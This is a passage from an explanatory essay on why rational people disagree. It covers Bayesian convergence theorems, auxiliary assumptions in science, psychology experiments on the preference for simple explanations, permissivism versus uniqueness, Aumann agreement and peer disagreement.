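| 2 | 16 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| 5 | 128 to 1 (99.2%) | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| 10 | 4,096 to 1 (99.98%) | 256 to 1 (99.6%) |

The believer's odds are always 16 times the doubter's, but their probabilities converge as both approach certainty, and after ten results they differ by less than half a percentage point. If each result instead has a Bayes factor of 1, so that it favors neither side, they will still be at 80% and 20% after ten million results.

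### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when opinions converge. Call the two people's probabilities P and Q. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it with three conditions:

1. P and Q see the same growing stream of evidence, and Q gives some probability to every finite stretch of it that P considers possible.
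2. The evidence is complete, meaning that the whole stream would settle every question they have opinions about.
3. P is "absolutely continuous" with respect to Q, meaning that P gives zero probability to everything that Q gives zero probability.

Write Pₙ and Qₙ for their probabilities after n pieces of evidence. P is then certain, with probability 1, that

the largest value of |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)|, over all claims A, tends to 0 as n grows

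Empirically equivalent theories fail the second condition, because no evidence could settle which of them is true. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem only for predictions about future observations. That version applies to the believer and the doubter, but they already agreed about every future observation.

Belot (2022), in *Gravity and Grace*, illustrates the difference with a coin. Enough tosses will show how biased it is, but no number of tosses will show which country minted it. He also discusses the Earth's gravity. A solid ball and a hollow shell of the same mass can pull on everything outside them in exactly the same way, so someone who could measure only that pull would never learn which one they were orbiting. For the Earth, geologists have other evidence, such as earthquake waves.

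Even when the evidence is complete, the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement might take, and it describes what is expected under P, which need not happen. The philosopher Clark Glymour similarly objected that a related theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth.

The third condition can fail for reasonable people too. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the sun *never* turning into cake. Suppose one person follows this rule, and another gives half their belief to it and half to an exceptionless law that the sun stays a star. After 98 days on which the sun stays a star, the second person is 99% sure that it will never turn into cake, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. With each further day that the sun stays a star, their predictions for the next day get closer, but their probabilities that it will never turn into cake move further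 apart.

A theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that the second person, who shares half their prior with the first, should give a 50% chance to eventual agreement and a 50% chance to the largest gap between their probabilities growing towards 1. But the first person, who follows Laplace's rule, is certain that they will agree, because the rule implies that a cake will arrive some day and refute the law.

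### Blaming different assumptions

New evidence can also make people disagree more. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person gives a theory a 10% probability and another gives it 90%. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. Both people give a 50% probability to the claim "either the coin landed heads and the theory is true, or it landed tails and the theory is false". When they learn that the coin landed heads, the first person lowers that probability to 10% and the second raises it to 90%. Neither has made a mistake, because the effect of the result on the claim's probability depends on how probable each already thought the theory was.

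Auxiliary assumptions have the same effect in science. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to work out how much a failed prediction should count against a theory. Let h be the theory, a the auxiliary assumption and d the failed prediction. Suppose d rules out h and a together, but fits every other combination equally well. Then

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a | h))

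The numerator is the prior probability that the theory is true and the auxiliary assumption false. The denominator is everything that survives.

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted if no unknown planet was pulling on it. Suppose that before learning this, two astronomers were both 90% sure of Newton's theory, but one was 50% sure there was no such planet and the other was 95% sure. The first should still be 82% sure of the theory, while the second should drop to 31%. They now disagree about whether the theory is probably right, even though they started equally sure of it and saw the same evidence.

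When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to an unknown planet and calculated where it must be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way when Mercury's orbit also differed from Newtonian predictions, and he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

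The formula's weak point is its assumption that all the theories not ruled out by the evidence fit it equally well. An unknown planet could have pulled Uranus in countless ways, so the hypothesis that there is some unknown planet gives Uranus's actual path a low probability. The hypothesis that Newton was wrong somehow is just as vague, so the two might lose equal support for their vagueness, but nobody can calculate how much the second loses. Gershman defends the assumption as a description of how people think, because people tend to expect a few causes with reliable effects.

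Gershman applies the model to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident of what they already believed. This could be rational if each group suspected researchers on the other side of slanting their results, but it could also be wishful thinking. Gershman says it is unresolved whether people are rational in this way.

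Sometimes people can settle such a dispute by testing the auxiliary assumption on its own. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under bombardment. Assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported flashes on a screen, and Ernest Rutherford's assistants did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick then showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have come out. The assumption that the Devil is good at burying fossils can't be tested in this way.

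### Weighing simplicity against other virtues

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described another source of disagreement in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn thought scientists largely agree that theories should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, but that these criteria don't work like a set of rules. Each criterion is vague, so followers of Copernicus and of Ptolemy could each call their own system simpler.

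Criteria for choosing a theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, can conflict, and people weigh them differently. Suppose theory A scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity, while theory B scores 6 and 8. Someone who counts accuracy double will prefer A, by 22 points to 20, while someone who counts simplicity double will prefer B, by 22 to 17.

Critics accused Kuhn of making the choice of theory a matter of taste. He replied that shared values can limit scientists' choices without dictating them, and that some variety in those choices is useful. If all scientists applied one rule, they might all abandon an old theory too early, or nobody might work on a new one long enough to find out how well it works. These risks are a good reason for scientists to work on different theories, but they don't show that scientists should have different beliefs.

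### Experiments on the preference for simplicity

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how people weigh simplicity against probability. Students read about an alien with two symptoms, which could be caused by a single disease or by two other diseases that each cause one symptom. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% of students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

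Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease in the simpler explanation, while 610 and 620 had the two diseases in the complex one. If those two diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, which makes the complex explanation ten times as probable. Even so, 39% of students chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, the students as a group chose as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 for the simpler explanation and then used the numbers correctly.

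Students' preference for the simpler explanation shrank when they no longer had to work out how often two diseases occur together. In one version of the experiment, 61% chose the simpler explanation although it was less probable. When Lombrozo told other students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose it.

Newer experiments suggest one way the preference arises. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, ran three studies with 982 people in total. In the first, 291 people read scenarios like that of a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both faults, while worn gears cause one and a winding malfunction causes the other. Some participants learned that each defect occurs in 80% of the clocks, and compared two explanations:

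- spring-plugs, but neither of the other defects: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%
- both of the other defects, but not spring-plugs: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The complex explanation is four times as probable, but on average people rated the simpler one more probable. They seem to have ignored the words "but neither of the other defects". In Sober's terms, they treated an explanation that denied the other causes as if it were only silent about them. In the later studies, the bias shrank when the researchers made the absent causes matter more.

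Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, compared people's preferences with the penalty that Bayes' theorem requires for flexible models. They showed 202 people ten dots scattered around a hidden point and asked which of two shapes contained the point. A line can produce dots in more places than a single spot can, so the penalty applies to the line. On a scale where 1 is the correct penalty, people averaged 4.7 when comparing a line with a spot, but only 0.2 when comparing a longer line with a shorter one. Individuals varied widely. New participants still preferred simpler shapes when told to pick the shape nearest the centre of the dots, a task in which the penalty is useless. An eLife reviewer questioned whether results from only four pairs of shapes would hold for others.

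Psychologists disagree about what purpose the preference for simple explanations serves. The University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals* describes seven experiments with 2,820 people, who also preferred simple ways of achieving an outcome, so the researchers think the preference is part of a general liking for efficiency. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 people, who relied on simplicity more when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to be efficient. Those who relied on it were slower but more often right, so the preference doesn't seem to be just a way of saving mental effort.

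People also don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports on 544 adults tested with three arrangements of causes and effects. The preference was strong for one arrangement, modest for another and reversed for the third. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) attribute such results to two rules of thumb, one favoring simpler explanations and the other favoring more complex ones.

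### Why everyone agrees about the cake

The bias in these experiments is too weak to explain why almost everyone expects the sun to remain a star. Odds of 4 to 1 would still give the cake theory a 20% probability. People also know a lot about stars and cakes, while Lombrozo's students knew nothing about alien diseases except what she told them.

A more likely explanation is a shared habit of using some properties rather than others to predict the future. People everywhere expect things to stay green, not grue. None of the usual measures of simplicity favours the cake theory, so people also have no reason to disagree about it on those grounds. The measures conflict for quantum mechanics, so people who all prefer simplicity can still disagree about whether to count laws or worlds.

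But a shared bias would explain people's agreement without showing that they are right. If a factory sets a thousand clocks five minutes fast, the clocks will agree but show the wrong time.

### Is there only one rational response to the evidence?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2005 that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any claim, a view now called uniqueness. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes permits several.

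White asks us to imagine a juror who knows that the evidence permits either verdict. The juror could study the evidence for weeks and reach a verdict, or take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either way the juror ends up with a permitted belief, so it is hard to see why studying the evidence is a better way to reach the truth. But it plainly is better, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both verdicts.

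Permissivists can answer that people have reason to trust their own standards over a pill. Suppose we score an opinion by its squared distance from the truth, so that lower is better. Someone who is 80% sure of a theory expects their own opinion to score

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Someone who is 80% confident in a claim expects their own opinion to get a Brier score of 0.16 and an opinion of 20% to get 0.52, where lower is better. A pill that gives them either opinion with equal chance has an expected score of 0.34, so they should refuse it. This explains why a permissivist isn't indifferent to the pill. However, someone at 20% can use the same calculation to conclude that their own opinion is better, so White can still ask what entitles either of them to prefer their own.

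The best argument for permissivism is that uniqueness requires a single correct prior for every theory, and nobody knows how to find one. The principle of indifference and Solomonoff's rule both depend on an arbitrary choice, and Titelbaum's proof rules out any purely formal replacement. White's supporters can reply that a correct prior may exist even if nobody knows it, just as a long sum has an answer before anyone works it out. But the analogy is weak, because people agree on how to check a sum and have no agreed way to check a prior.

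A moderate permissivism therefore seems more plausible than uniqueness, at least for theories that no evidence can separate. Almost all permissivists would still say that the person who is 99% sure of cake tomorrow is irrational, so they too need some standard for priors, even if it is less precise than White's.

### What to learn from someone who disagrees

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they are Bayesians with the same priors and have common knowledge of each other's opinions (*Aumann agreement*). Common knowledge means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

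Suppose two people start with even odds on a theory, and each then makes an independent private observation. One announces odds of 2 to 1 for the theory and the other announces 4 to 1 against it. Because both know they started at even odds, they can tell that the first person's evidence has a Bayes factor of 2 and the second's has a Bayes factor of 1/4, without either describing what they saw. Multiplying the two gives 1/2, so both should now hold odds of 2 to 1 against the theory.

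The theorem doesn't apply to the believer and the doubter at the start of this section, because they have different priors. If the believer hears that the doubter's odds are 4 to 1 against the theory, and knows that this is just the doubter's prior, the believer learns nothing about the theory. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* gives an example in which two people hear a man say that a drug is unsafe. One trusts him to some extent, but the other thinks he would say so whatever the facts were, so their opinions of the drug move further apart.

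People might still doubt their own priors when they learn where those priors came from. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most of his contemporaries accepted a sharp distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most students at Harvard, where Quine taught, rejected it. Cohen realized he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, although he didn't think Oxford students had better evidence. This is a good reason to be less confident in a prior, but it isn't a reason to adopt any particular alternative.

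Philosophers call people "peers" if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Conciliationists such as David Christensen think that disagreement with a peer should usually make us less confident. In his best-known example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If each makes a mistake 5% of the time, they are equally likely to be the only one who is wrong, and both could be wrong, so neither should be more than about 49% confident in their own answer.

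Nielsen and Stewart object that disagreement isn't always a sign of a mistake, since two Bayesians can reason perfectly from the same evidence and still disagree. That seems right when people know they differ only in their priors, but they rarely know this. When a supporter of many worlds meets an equally informed critic, the two may differ only in how they weigh simple laws against extra worlds, or the supporter may have missed a flaw in the derivation of the Born rule. The possibility of a missed flaw is a reason for the supporter to become less confident, even if a difference in priors isn't.

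### Suspending judgement, holding odds or using a default

Someone who can't settle such a disagreement could suspend judgement, which might mean refusing to give any probability or giving only a range, such as 20% to 80%. Giving each theory 50% is different, because it is a definite opinion and would make a bet at 2 to 1 look attractive. William James pointed out in 1896 that finding truth and avoiding error are different goals. Two people who both think a theory is 80% probable may therefore differ about whether to believe it, because one minds being wrong more than the other.

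Another option is to assign odds to the theories without choosing one. People can then work out whether their disagreement matters in practice. Suppose that launching the colony ship that will travel out of our reach means giving up 1 unit of good. If the colonists continue to exist after we lose contact, the launch does 10 units of good, and otherwise none. The believer, who puts the chance that they continue to exist at 80%, expects 8 units, and the doubter, who puts it at 20%, expects 2, so both should launch. If the benefit were only 3 units, they would expect 2.4 and 0.6, and only the believer should launch.

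Someone who has suspended judgement can't do this calculation, but they can use Manski's minimax regret rule. With a benefit of 3 units, launching wastes at most 1 unit and staying at home loses at most 2, so under the rule they should launch. The rule doesn't require arbitrary odds, but it gives the same answer however far-fetched the theory is. By the same reasoning, people should pay to prevent any imaginary disaster that would cost more than twice as much as preventing it, so the rule is sensible only for theories already worth taking seriously.

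People can also work with a theory without believing it, as many physicists seem to do with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. People who do this can use different default theories for different tasks without contradicting themselves.

People who adopt a theory as a working default risk coming to believe it. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched screens of aliens instead of reading the numbers, then chose an explanation and estimated how common each disease was. In one version, the complex explanation was twice as probable, and 7% of the aliens had the single disease that served as the simpler explanation. Students who had chosen the simpler explanation estimated 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the explanation probably inflated the estimates, rather than high estimates leading students to choose it, because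 the students made this error only when the simpler explanation was improbable. If that is right, people who adopt a default for convenience should first write down how probable they think it is.
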